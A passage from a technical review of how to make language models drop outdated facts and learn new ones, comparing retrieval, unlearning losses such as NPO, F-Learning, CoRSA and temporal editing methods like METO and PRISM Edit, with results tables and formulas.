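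Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) come closer to an answer in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then trained them on the same sentences with a different answer. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both.

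The training sentences never stated that the old answer had stopped being true. Davidson and colleagues expect most real updates to leave this out too, though this surely varies. Reports that Croatia had adopted the euro also mentioned the kuna, but a short profile of a new chief executive may not mention the previous one. A test set for outdated facts should therefore include a yes-or-no question about the old answer, such as "Is the kuna Croatia's currency?"

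OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a related weakness on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. Davidson and colleagues asked the models whether a particular song held a particular position in a given week. The models rejected other songs from the top ten more reliably than the song that had held the position the week before or after. Because the questions named a week, these errors came from confusing neighbouring periods, and a model that knew the current chart perfectly could still make them.

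Each update to a model can damage earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. When the training for each fact repeated a single statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46 percent. Varying the examples for later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 points, while varying the earlier fact's own examples made no clear difference. A developer who updates a model every month therefore needs to repeat the tests for earlier updates each time.

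### Supplying a current document

Retrieval avoids all this damage because it doesn't change the weights. In Kim and colleagues' version, a program turned the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers, then selected the passages whose lists best matched the question's. The T5 model then answered with those passages in its input. Among the March answers that matched either the old or the new fact, 15 percent were outdated, compared with 52 percent after full further training.

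Kim and colleagues warn that their benchmark made retrieval easy. Many questions reused the wording of the passage that answered them, and the model only had to copy a name or number from it. They argue that further training is still necessary for tasks in which a model must combine many facts without looking each one up. For example, a system asked to plan a week in Split may search for hotels and ferries but not for the currency, and the model could then write the budget in kuna.

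Retrieval also works only if the model follows the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. O'Neill and colleagues found that Qwen3 usually does. Most of the facts they invented, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets colder, contradicted general knowledge. With the relevant fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91 percent of the questions correctly under lenient marking, compared with 4 percent without it.

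Earlier models were less reliable. Jang and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which models gave false answers even after receiving updated information, and larger models had a worse problem. According to *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), researchers have often created conflicts between a passage and what a model learned in training by swapping one name for another in the passage. Results from these tests are hard to apply to outdated facts, because a model that ignores a false passage, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, is still right about the world, but it would be wrong if it ignored a genuine report about the euro.

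Even a model that answers from retrieved documents needs the right ones. A search for Croatia's currency can return both a travel guide from 2019 and a central bank page from 2023, and the model has to identify the later one. *When Benchmarks Age* found that an old passage can lead a model to an old answer. Öncel and colleagues report that in earlier work with the same kind of news questions, accuracy fell for more recent events even when models could retrieve articles. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they point out that choosing between retrieved answers depends on recognizing which one is correct. In their experiments, training on the new answer failed to update this ability.

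Some systems let the model decide when to search. Searching only when the model is unsure works badly for outdated facts, because a model may be entirely confident that Croatia still uses the kuna. Confidence can also depend on how a question is asked. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model that Davidson and colleagues tested, refused most requests to supply little-known facts but was less cautious when asked to confirm them. A safer rule is to search whenever a question concerns an office-holder, a price, a law or anything else that can change, however confident the model is.

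### When to leave the weights alone

For a service that answers direct questions about a known set of changing facts, retrieval is usually the better choice. An assistant for travellers to Croatia could look up the currency on a dated official page before every answer about money. The model would still have the history of the kuna in its weights, and the operator could handle the next change by replacing a page. If the page also says when each currency was in use, the assistant can answer questions about 2015 from the same source.

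The developer should test the complete system, with search switched on, using the direct, reworded and indirect questions from the earlier test set. The indirect ones matter most because they show whether the system searches when a question doesn't mention the currency. The developer should also add an outdated page to the search results and check that the model relies on the newer one.

Continued pretraining makes sense when a model is out of date on too many subjects to list, but it is a poor way to guarantee that the model will stop giving one particular outdated answer. If the model must work offline, or if a single failed search could lead it to give an old drug dose that hurts someone, the developer needs a method that targets the specific fact.

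## Removing the old answer before teaching the new one

The most direct way to remove a specific fact is to train the model against its old answer, such as the kuna for Croatia's currency. Some researchers do this before they train the model on the new answer. Others lower the probability of the old answer and raise that of the new one at the same time.

### Four losses that lower an answer's probability

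Let x be a question, y its answer, p(y|x) the probability the model now gives that answer, and p₀(y|x) the probability it gave before unlearning. The forget set F pairs questions with old answers, and R is the retain set. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a quantity called the loss.

Gradient ascent uses the loss

L_GA = average over F of log p(y|x).

Training lowers the old answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit, so the training has no natural end point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that forgetting improved only briefly before the model's general ability dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. For a one-word answer, each step lowers the answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The steps are therefore small while the model is confident in the old answer, the kuna,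 and largest once it has almost stopped giving it.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA − λ × average over R of log p(y|x),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term still has no lower limit. When Zhang and colleagues made Llama 2 forget 1 percent of the invented authors in TOFU, both losses brought the model closest to a retrained one at the sixth training step, and the result then deteriorated sharply. The best stopping point varied from task to task without a clear pattern. The second term also protects only what the retain set covers, as SUITE showed for facts close to the target.

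A third loss replaces the practice with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L_KL = L_GA + λ × average over R of Σ p(w|x) log [p(w|x) / p₀(w|x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next word w. The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two models make identical predictions. This loss also failed to bring the model acceptably close to a retrained one when the task was to forget 5 or 10 percent of the authors. For outdated facts it has a further drawback, because it treats the original model as the standard. If a retain passage gives a price in kuna without a date, the penalty helps to keep the kuna in place.

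Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log [1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β],

where β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA with each example multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β),

which is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the old answer becomes improbable. The table shows how hard each loss pushes down the score of a one-word answer that began with a probability of 0.9, taking β as 1.

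| Probability of the old answer now | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, when 10 percent of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO with a retain term came close to the retrained model while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Unexpectedly, raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as retention, perhaps because the model kept the form of its answers and lost only the facts. Raising it from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse.

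NPO tends to fail by stopping too soon. Once the training questions no longer produce the old answer, W is close to zero, even if other wordings still produce it. That would explain why NPO left more facts recoverable than gradient difference in Peleg and colleagues' tests. Even when NPO works, the model replaces the forgotten answer with a fluent wrong one, which is a problem here. None of the four forget terms includes the euro, so a model that has unlearned the kuna might name the lira.

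### Subtracting what the old facts taught

F-Learning, the method that Ni and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the missing step. It has three stages, where θ stands for all the model's weights and FT for fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the model on the old facts and record the change in its weights, v = FT(θ, old facts) − θ.
2. Go back to the original weights and subtract a multiple of that change, θ′ = θ − λv.
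3. Fine-tune the result on the new facts, θ\* = FT(θ′, new facts).

The first stage trains the model on the outdated answers to find the direction in which the weights move when it learns them. The second stage then moves the weights the opposite way by subtracting that change, v. If the first stage took only one training step, the subtraction would be exactly a step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two differ, because v stops growing once the model has learned the old facts thoroughly. The subtraction therefore has a fixed size and can't keep growing as the change from gradient ascent does.

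Ni and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections, zsRE (questions and answers) and CounterFact. The table gives their results for LLaMA2-7B in percent. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that edits thousands of facts at once.

| Method | zsRE reliability | zsRE generality | zsRE specificity | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generality | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
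| Before the update | 43.70 | 43.17 | – | 18.47 | 16.95 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.02 | 74.67 | 70.51 | 65.99 | 44.08 | 28.34 |
| MEMIT | 83.57 | 79.06 | 70.52 | 61.94 | 37.45 | 21.90 |
| F-Learning | 84.65 | 81.51 | 70.92 | 69.53 | 45.56 | 28.41 |
| F-Learning, LoRA subtraction | 82.43 | 77.38 | 71.04 | 78.73 | 51.67 | 29.49 |

On zsRE, forgetting first raised reliability by 3.6 points and generality by 6.8 but hardly affected specificity. On CounterFact, about 70 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same changed, whether or not the model forgot first. The method therefore helped the model learn the new answers but did little to protect the rest. With another model, BLOOM-7B, forgetting first raised reliability by only 0.2 points over plain fine-tuning but raised specificity by 5.5.

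Ni and colleagues report that subtracting a change from full fine-tuning could completely destroy the model's core functions. They therefore tried the version in the last row of the table, which computes v with LoRA because it alters the model less, and keeps full fine-tuning for the new facts. The right multiple also varied widely. For LLaMA2-7B, they set λ to 0.3 on zsRE and 0.1 on CounterFact with full fine-tuning, but to 3 with the LoRA version.

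The middle stage, subtraction, changed the model's answer in some cases but not in others. When asked which artist created *Call the Doctor*, the model first said "Riders in the Sky", then "Doctor Who" after the subtraction, and finally the target answer, "The X-Files". It called a footballer a midfielder both before and after the subtraction, then a "goalkeeper" after training on the target answer, "winger".

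The experiment provides limited evidence about removing outdated facts, because the researchers first trained the model on the old answers for three full passes to make sure it knew them. The subtraction then had to undo recent fine-tuning in the same question format, which is probably easier than removing a fact the model absorbed from thousands of scattered pages. The researchers also warn that subtracting facts the model never knew can damage its normal knowledge.

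The "new" answers were also false. Using false answers guaranteed that the model hadn't already learned them, but it meant that nobody tested a fact that had actually changed. The old answers weren't always right either. One record replaces Trinity College with the University of Michigan as the place where Watts Humphrey studied, but lists the Illinois Institute of Technology as the correct answer.

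### Retests on newer models

Other researchers have since used F-Learning as a baseline without first teaching the model the old facts. In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. F-Learning succeeded on 25 percent of edits with 85 percent specificity, and plain fine-tuning succeeded on 20 percent with 79 percent specificity. MEMIT succeeded on 95 percent, although with only 60 percent specificity, so F-Learning's advantage over fine-tuning was real but of little practical use.

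Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. They tested F-Learning on two models and three sets of facts. In all six combinations, models trained with F-Learning gave the new answer to reworded questions more often than models trained with plain LoRA fine-tuning, by 1 to 11 points. But F-Learning lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 71.7 to about 59 percent, while plain LoRA fine-tuning lowered it by about a point at most.

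Forgetting first has also failed as a general aid to learning. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, adapted F-Learning to teach a small Llama model five skills and subjects, including arithmetic problems and dentistry. Average accuracy was 38.4 percent, against 39.1 percent for plain fine-tuning. Their own method mixes forgetting with learning, taking one weak step of gradient ascent on unrelated material for every seven learning examples, and reached 40.9 percent.

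The strongest claim for a separate forgetting stage comes from an experiment on a single fact. In *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, Ngugi (2025) tried to make a small Microsoft model say that Google, instead of Meta, developed the programming library PyTorch. Direct fine-tuning removed the old answer but never produced the new one. Training the model first to reply that it wasn't sure, and then to say "Google", produced the new answer 98.5 percent of the time, but the test used the same 20 wordings as the training. The failure of direct fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, in which every method, including plain LoRA, produced the new answer for 97 or 98 percent of the training questions.

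### Lowering one answer while raising the other

Forgetting and learning can work against each other in F-Learning, since the training on new facts starts from a model that the subtraction may have damaged. Jung and colleagues therefore remove the old answer during the edit. Methods such as MEMIT search for a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer when they add it to the model's internal state. CoME also searches for a vector δ′ that produces the old answer. Both vectors include whatever the model needs to answer such a question at all, so CoME estimates the shared part, δ″, and subtracts only the remainder:

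target state = original state + δ − α(δ′ − δ″).

Adding CoME to an editing method called PMET on Llama 3 8B raised success on reworded questions from 79.2 to 83.6 percent but lowered specificity from 75.3 to 73.3. These results used an α of 0.1 and limited the subtraction to the largest fifth of the entries. In tests with GPT-J, a larger α increased both the gain and the loss. Jung and colleagues warn that removal may be undesirable for facts that were true in the past.

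CoRSA, the method that Nguyen and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed for models that receive one update after another. It starts from the margin between the two answers,

m = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer),

which is negative before the update. Suppose the update raises it to a positive value γ, and later training on other facts changes the weights by Δ. Then

m afterwards ≥ γ + g·Δ − (κ/2)‖Δ‖²,

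where g is the slope of the margin at the updated weights and κ is a limit on how sharply it curves nearby. The old answer can't overtake the new one while the right-hand side stays above zero. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so CoRSA tries to make γ large and κ small.

To increase γ, CoRSA adds a second loss to ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer:

L_pref = −log σ(β log [p(new)/p₀(new)] − β log [p(old)/p₀(old)]),

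where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is direct preference optimization, a common way of training a model to favour one reply over another. NPO is the same loss without the preferred reply. The addition matters because fine-tuning on "euro" alone can leave the kuna probable, or even make it more so, when the two training sentences are nearly identical. To reduce κ, CoRSA computes each training step at a nearby point where the loss is worse, which steers the weights towards regions where small changes do little harm. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, it removes the conflicting parts.

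The table gives results in percent for Qwen3-4B after one batch of CounterFact updates. The unedited model scored 71.7 on MMLU.

| Method | New answer to reworded questions | Old answer to reworded questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 25.3 | 9.8 | 70.5 |
| MEMIT | 27.0 | 8.6 | 55.1 |
| F-Learning | 28.7 | 7.1 | 58.3 |
| CoRSA | 39.7 | 1.3 | 70.8 |

CoRSA did best on every measure, but the table shows that the old answer caused few of the failures. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave neither the old answer nor the new one to about 65 percent of the reworded questions. Eliminating the old answer could have added at most 10 points. CounterFact's rewordings often begin with an unrelated sentence, which may explain many of the other failures.

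Old answers can also return after further training. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the updated Qwen model on a different set of facts, old answers reappeared in 17 percent of cases with plain LoRA, 11 percent with F-Learning and 8 percent with CoRSA. They also tested the methods on AToKe, a dataset of real changes such as the succession of chief executives at Amazon. With CoRSA, Llama 3.1 8B learned 98 percent of the new facts, but its forgetting rate for earlier information outside the update was 27 percent, compared with 46 percent for F-Learning and 55 percent for plain LoRA.

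Other recent work supports contrasting the old and new answers, though less directly. *PASTA* (2026) used preference training to overwrite old knowledge and raised accuracy on updated facts from 2 to 82 percent, but it attributes most of the gain to the number of practice questions. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) found that a preference-based method learned new facts better than ordinary fine-tuning and retained more old ones. The method also mixed in general preference data, which may account for the better retention.

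### How editing and unlearning fail differently

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, treat editing and unlearning as the same optimization problem. Both minimize

L_task + λ₁ L_pres + λ₂ R,

where L_task measures how far the model is from the desired answers, L_pres how much its other answers have changed, and R the size of the change to the weights. Only the desired answers differ. For an edit, the target is a specific reply, such as the euro. For unlearning, it is a neutral spread of probability that favours no reply.

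They compared a leading editing method, AlphaEdit, with a leading unlearning method, ReLearn, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. The facts came from economics, physics, history and biology, and were arranged from broad concepts down to specific cases to show how far a change spread. They also asked open-ended questions and sorted the failures into six types. The figures below are percentages. For editing, they add up to more than 100 across all six types, so the types must overlap.

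| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer remains | 20 | 35 |
| Related facts change by mistake | 35 | 15 |
| Model contradicts itself | 30 | 12 |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18 | 10 |

The effects of editing spread too far, while those of unlearning did not spread far enough, and an analysis of the weights suggests why. The editing method, AlphaEdit, mostly rotated the directions in which the model represents information, which redirects them to a new answer. The unlearning method, ReLearn, mostly shrank some of these directions, which weakens the old answer without supplying a new one.

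The contrast between unlearning and editing needs care because ReLearn, the unlearning method, was also supposed to teach the new answer. Luo and colleagues put the rewritten facts in its retain set, but it barely learned them. Its accuracy on the updated subjects was at most about 30 percent on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. A method that changes so little will naturally leave related facts alone. Editing reached 50 to 60 percent in economics, the best case. History was the hardest subject to update with either method, and its scores sometimes hardly moved even with many training examples.

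### Whether the right answer returns by itself

Removal alone would be enough if the correct answer were already in the weights and the model gave it once the old one was removed. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RESTOR* by planting errors in Llama 3 8B, which initially answered 65 percent of questions about 1,051 facts concerning 50 famous people correctly. They trained the model on 3,000 passages containing false versions of those facts, then applied unlearning methods to the passages, using ordinary web text as the retain set. None of the methods had access to the correct answers.

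The table covers one version of the experiment, in which the false passages had reduced accuracy to 46 percent. The first three columns of figures show what happened to the answers those passages had made wrong.

| Method | Right answer recovered | Different wrong answer | False answer unchanged | Accuracy on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% | 63% |
| KL-based unlearning | 39% | 50% | 11% | 42% |
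| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% | 35% |

NPO restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent removed the false answers about as often as the KL-based method, but the model usually gave another wrong answer instead, and 32 percent of the answers that had survived the false passages were ruined. A test that measured only forgetting would not have shown this difference. Both weaker methods did better when the forget set contained the false statements without the unrelated material around them, and KL-based unlearning then reached 58 percent.

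Recovery depended on how well the model had originally learned the fact. Citizenship and spoken languages usually came back, but causes of death and awards mostly did not. No method helped with the more diffuse damage caused by inserting famous names into unrelated passages, for example by changing every "John" to "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on the affected people had fallen from 67 to 31 percent, and it stayed between 28 and 32 percent after unlearning.

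The successful cases were also easier than most real ones. Rezaei and colleagues planted the errors by training a LoRA adapter, then ran the unlearning on the same adapter's parameters. The original model's weights never changed, so setting the adapter to zero would have restored the model exactly.

Outdated facts also differ in the order of events. In RESTOR the right answer came first and the wrong one later, so going back was an improvement. But the kuna came before the euro, and a model that goes back from the kuna arrives at the dinar. It can answer "euro" only if it has already learned that answer, and Hossain and colleagues found that most outdated answers have a different cause. A developer can check by asking the question with a recent date. If the model then answers "euro", removing the undated link to the kuna might be enough. If it doesn't, somebody has to supply the new answer.

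### Choosing between removal and replacement

When no current answer exists, as with a withdrawn drug dose, NPO with a retain term is a safer starting point than gradient ascent. Training the model towards a fixed refusal, as JensUn++ does, also avoids fluent wrong answers, which would be dangerous if someone asked about a dose.

When a current answer exists, the evidence favours replacing the old one directly. The developer can train the model on many wordings of the new answer, then test it on wordings not used in training and check whether the remaining errors are the old answer or something else. If most are something else, as they were on CounterFact, more varied examples are likely to help more than further forgetting. If the old answer keeps appearing, adding a preference term that contrasts the two answers is a better next step than a separate forgetting stage, because in Nguyen and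 colleagues' tests it reduced the old answer further and did less damage.

F-Learning's subtraction makes most sense under the conditions in which Ni and colleagues tested it. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on last year's price list and kept the weights from before and after. The difference between them is the change that taught the model the old prices, so the company can subtract λ times that difference before training on the new list. No such record exists for a fact the model learned in its original training. In either case, the developer should test general knowledge and neighbouring facts right after the subtraction, when it is still easy to try a smaller λ.

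A single update may delete some facts and replace others. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) found that a method that handled the conflicts between these two goals did better on each than one that trained for both at once and ignored the conflicts. A developer doing both should at least score the deletions and replacements separately.

Removing the old answer and replacing it directly both risk damaging the model's knowledge of what used to be true, because the model uses much of the same computation for dated and undated questions. The retain set should therefore include dated questions whose correct answer is still the old one, such as what currency people in Zagreb used in 2015.

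## Changing the present answer while keeping the past one

An edit that makes a model answer that Croatia uses the euro can also make it answer that Croatia used the euro in 2015. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by recording each answer with the dates when it was true, either in the model's weights or in a separate store.

### How well models answer dated questions before any edit

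Unedited models also get many questions about the past wrong, so a low historical score after an edit doesn't prove that the edit erased anything. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on facts that had changed over time, such as a country's leader or an athlete's club. GPT-4o, the best of them, answered 72 percent of the questions correctly when the questions named a single day and 76 percent when they gave the whole period. Llama 3.1 8B, which is closer in size to the models that editing researchers use, answered 48 and 53 percent correctly.

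Scores also varied with the subject. They averaged about 80 percent for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organizations. Zhu and colleagues suspect that public sources contain less detail about when staff changes and transfers happened. The US presidency is therefore an unusually easy example, and success with it is weak evidence of how a method would handle a football club's head coaches.

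Some questions gave the period indirectly, such as which team Kobe Bryant played for when George W. Bush was president. GPT-4o answered 75 percent of these correctly, compared with 80 percent of similar questions with explicit dates. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 48 percent with explicit dates to 28 percent with indirect wording.

### What a single edit does to the old answer

Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this problem, AToKe, in 2023. It contains 8,820 chains of dated facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia. One chain lists the heads of the US government as Obama from 2009, Trump from 2017 and Biden from 2021. Each chain starts with the newest fact GPT-J could recall and ends with an invented successor, so that it always includes something that can't have been in the model's training data.

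The researchers edited GPT-J one fact at a time and included the new fact's dates in the editing prompt. They then asked the model about the current fact with and without a date, and about the old fact either by its dates or as "the previous" one. After one edit with ROME, the model correctly answered 99.99 percent of the dated questions about the current fact, but only 2.41 percent of those about the old one. Including the dates did not confine the edit to the new fact's period, as would be expected if past and present prompts share a key.

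Yin and colleagues propose a remedy, METO (multi-editing with time objective), which works on top of an existing editing method. It edits both the old fact and the new one into the model, each with its dates. It also trains the model to predict the dates, so that "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" continues with "2017 to 2021". It doesn't edit any facts older than the one the model previously gave as current, because Yin and colleagues assume the model already treats those as past.

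The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without METO. MEND is an editing method in which a separately trained network turns an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into an edit.

| Method | Current fact, dated | Current fact, undated | Old fact, dated | Old fact, "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 32.46 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
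| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 78.88 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 74.07 | 30.31 | 24.32 |
| MEND with METO | 83.26 | 25.41 | 30.14 | 30.17 |

METO raised MEMIT's score on dated historical questions from 2.22 to 30.31 percent, but lowered its score on dated current questions by 13 points. ROME's score on current questions barely fell, but its score on historical ones rose less than MEMIT's. In every case, the edited model still got more than two-thirds of the historical questions wrong.

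### Forgotten facts and facts the model never knew

Yin and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic forgetting, but they don't report how many of the historical questions GPT-J answered correctly before any edit. They chose starting facts that the model had recalled, which suggests it answered many of them correctly, though later work suggests far fewer.

In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) filtered the AToKe items more strictly. They asked GPT-J about the old and new facts in several wordings, and kept an item only if the model got every question about the old fact right and every question about the new one wrong. Of 8,819 single-edit items, 144 passed. An item could fail on either fact, so the result doesn't show how many failed because GPT-J didn't know the old one. But in tests on a different benchmark,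 Huang and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-J answered only 7 percent of dated historical questions correctly. Some of the old facts that AToKe counts as forgotten are therefore probably ones the model didn't know before editing.

The rest appears to be real. Zhao and colleagues also built their own benchmark, MTKE, and applied the same filter to it. On the 467 items that passed in one part of it, the unedited model had answered every historical question correctly. Even with METO, a method designed to preserve history, the edited model answered only 19 percent correctly when METO was combined with ROME and 27 percent when it was combined with MEMIT.

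### Where the date enters the computation

To find out why edits spread from one period to another, Huang and colleagues traced how LLaMA-3-8B answers dated questions. On 500 facts that the model got right, they repeated the tracing behind ROME, which restores internal states after noise has spoiled the answer, with the noise either on the subject's name or on the date. The effect of a state is

effect = P(right answer, state restored) − P(right answer, noise only).

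With noise on the subject, restoring the feed-forward output of layer 4 at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by 0.549 on average. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at that token made almost no difference when the noise was on the date. Information about the date instead travelled through attention steps to the last token of the prompt, where the effect reached 0.356 in layer 10.

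Huang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for the same subject under an old date and a new one. At the subject's last token, the cosine similarity between the two states stayed at 0.97 or above from layer 4 to layer 8, the layers that editing methods change. A date that comes after the subject can't affect the state there, and by this measure an earlier date hardly affects it either. At the last token of the prompt, the similarity rose to about 0.82 when information about the subject arrived, then fell to about 0.70 in the upper layers. They conclude that the early layers look up the subject regardless of the date and the later layers use the date to select an answer.

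In a further test on a model they had already edited, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the words of the date in a chosen range of layers. Blocking layers 2 to 8 cut the share of facts for which the model answered both dated questions correctly from 74 to 23 percent, but left its answers to undated questions unchanged. Blocking layers 9 to 15, where tracing had found the strongest flow of date information, had no effect on that share. The last token therefore has to take in information from the date in the early layers, even though the date doesn't change the model's answer until later layers.

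From the similarity of the subject states, Huang and colleagues derive a limit on editing at that position. Let ΔW be the change an edit makes to a weight matrix, and k_new and k_old the keys for the same subject in prompts with a new and an old date. Then

‖ΔW k_new − ΔW k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖,

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a vector or matrix. The left side is the difference between what the edit adds to the model's answer for the new date and what it adds for the old date. If the two keys almost coincide, the difference must be small, so the edit pushes both answers in the same direction.

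They treat the gap between the keys as practically zero and say that no training objective can overcome it. But at a cosine of 0.97, a write roughly four times as large as an ordinary one could still separate the keys. The inequality is therefore better read as showing that separation requires a larger write than as proving that it is impossible.

### One vector for both answers

PRISM Edit, the method that Huang and colleagues built on these findings, doesn't try to separate the dates at the subject's position. It looks for a single value v\* that the later layers can read as "Biden" when the prompt contains 2023 and as "Trump" when it contains 2025 or no date. If v₀ is the model's original state at that position, the method sets v\* = v₀ + δ and searches for the δ that minimizes

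L_new + λ_old L_old + λ_undated L_undated + Ω(δ).

Each L is −log p(right answer) for one kind of prompt: those dated after the change, those dated before it, and those with no date, where the right answer is the new one. The weights λ set how much the second and third terms count. Ω(δ) discourages large changes and side effects. The method then writes v\* into the feed-forward matrices of layers 4 to 8, as other editing methods do.

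The researchers tested 100 facts by inserting v\* directly into the running model, without changing any weights. The model answered all three kinds of prompts correctly for 98 of the facts. When they computed the vector from the new answer alone, as ROME does, the model correctly answered all the prompts with later dates but only 2 percent of those with earlier dates. A single vector can therefore hold both answers, as long as it is trained on both.

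For a larger test, Huang and colleagues compiled TimeConflict, which contains 22,708 changes from Wikidata that took effect after the start of 2023. It covers 24 relations and dates each change to the day. One record lists the mayor of Toronto as John Tory until February 2023 and Olivia Chow since July of that year. A second version of the dataset replaces each real successor with a random name, such as Thomas Müller for Toronto's new mayor, so the model can't already know the new answer.

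The table gives results, in percent, for LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 real changes. An answer counts as correct only if the model writes the right name. The last column is the share of facts for which the model got both dated questions right. AlphaEdit limits each edit to directions that other stored facts make little use of. Both AlphaEdit and MEMIT received the old and new facts as two separate edits.

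| Method | Current fact, dated | Current fact, undated | Old fact, dated | Both dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| METO | 30.5 | 20.4 | 39.7 | 13.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 19.4 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 37.4 |

PRISM Edit did best on every measure and took 5 seconds per fact, compared with 28 for METO. With the random successors, it got both dated answers right 23 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent for AlphaEdit.

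The unedited model (top row) gave the right old answer to only 16 percent of the historical questions, so it had got at least about three-quarters of PRISM Edit's correct historical answers wrong. The method mostly taught the model two facts, each tied to a date, when it had known neither. That is useful, but it differs from preserving historical facts the model already knew, and the experiment doesn't measure the two separately.

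Some of the records in TimeConflict are also poor examples of outdated facts. They present a later award, film role or place of study as replacing the earlier one, although a person who wins a second prize still has the first. Awards alone make up 40 of the 1,000 test records. None of the reported scores covers neighbouring facts or questions about "the previous" holder, so PRISM Edit's effect on either is unknown.

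The GPT-J results also bear on the claim that nobody can write two dated answers at one position. When the old and new facts were separate edits, AlphaEdit got both dated questions right for 95 percent of the TimeConflict records, close to PRISM Edit's 98 percent. Huang and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for AlphaEdit's strong results here. AlphaEdit did worse on the undated question, answering it correctly 48 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for PRISM Edit. People who ask about the present rarely add a date, so this gap matters more than the one on dated questions.

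### The weight given to history

The relative weights of the terms in PRISM Edit's objective determine whether accuracy drops for the present answer or the past one. Huang and colleagues tested different weights on 100 facts, so each percentage point in the table represents one fact.

| λ_old | λ_undated | Current fact, dated | Current fact, undated | Old fact, dated | Both dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
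| 1 | 0 | 76 | 45 | 67 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 73 | 39 | 77 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 64 | 36 | 78 | 56 |
| 1 | 2 | 79 | 72 | 57 | 46 |
| 2 | 2 | 79 | 74 | 72 | 59 |
| 3 | 2 | 73 | 76 | 74 | 55 |

Without the undated term, the model answered fewer than half of the undated questions correctly, and putting more weight on history lowered that share further. Raising λ_old from 2 to 3 produced one more correct historical answer but nine fewer correct answers about the present. With the undated term, the same increase produced two more correct historical answers and six fewer about the present. The researchers chose a weight of 2 for both.

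Even at that setting, when an edit failed, the model tended to get the new answer wrong rather than the old one. In a separate set of 100 facts, the edited model got at least one of the two dated questions wrong for 26. For those 26, it gave the right old answer 69 percent of the time but the right new answer only 27 percent. In 25 of them, v\* worked when the researchers inserted it directly, so the problem came from writing it into the model's weights along with 99 other edits. A developer who cares most about the current answer should therefore check it first, and could try smaller batches before changing the weights in the objective.

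### Keeping dated facts outside the original weights

If old and new answers interfere because they share weights, a developer can store the new ones elsewhere and use the original model to answer questions about the past. Zhao and colleagues' method, SPIKE, does this with a table of small vectors. For each new fact, it computes changes to the model's internal state at the start date, the end date and the subject in the prompt. It stores these changes under the fact's subject, relation and period.

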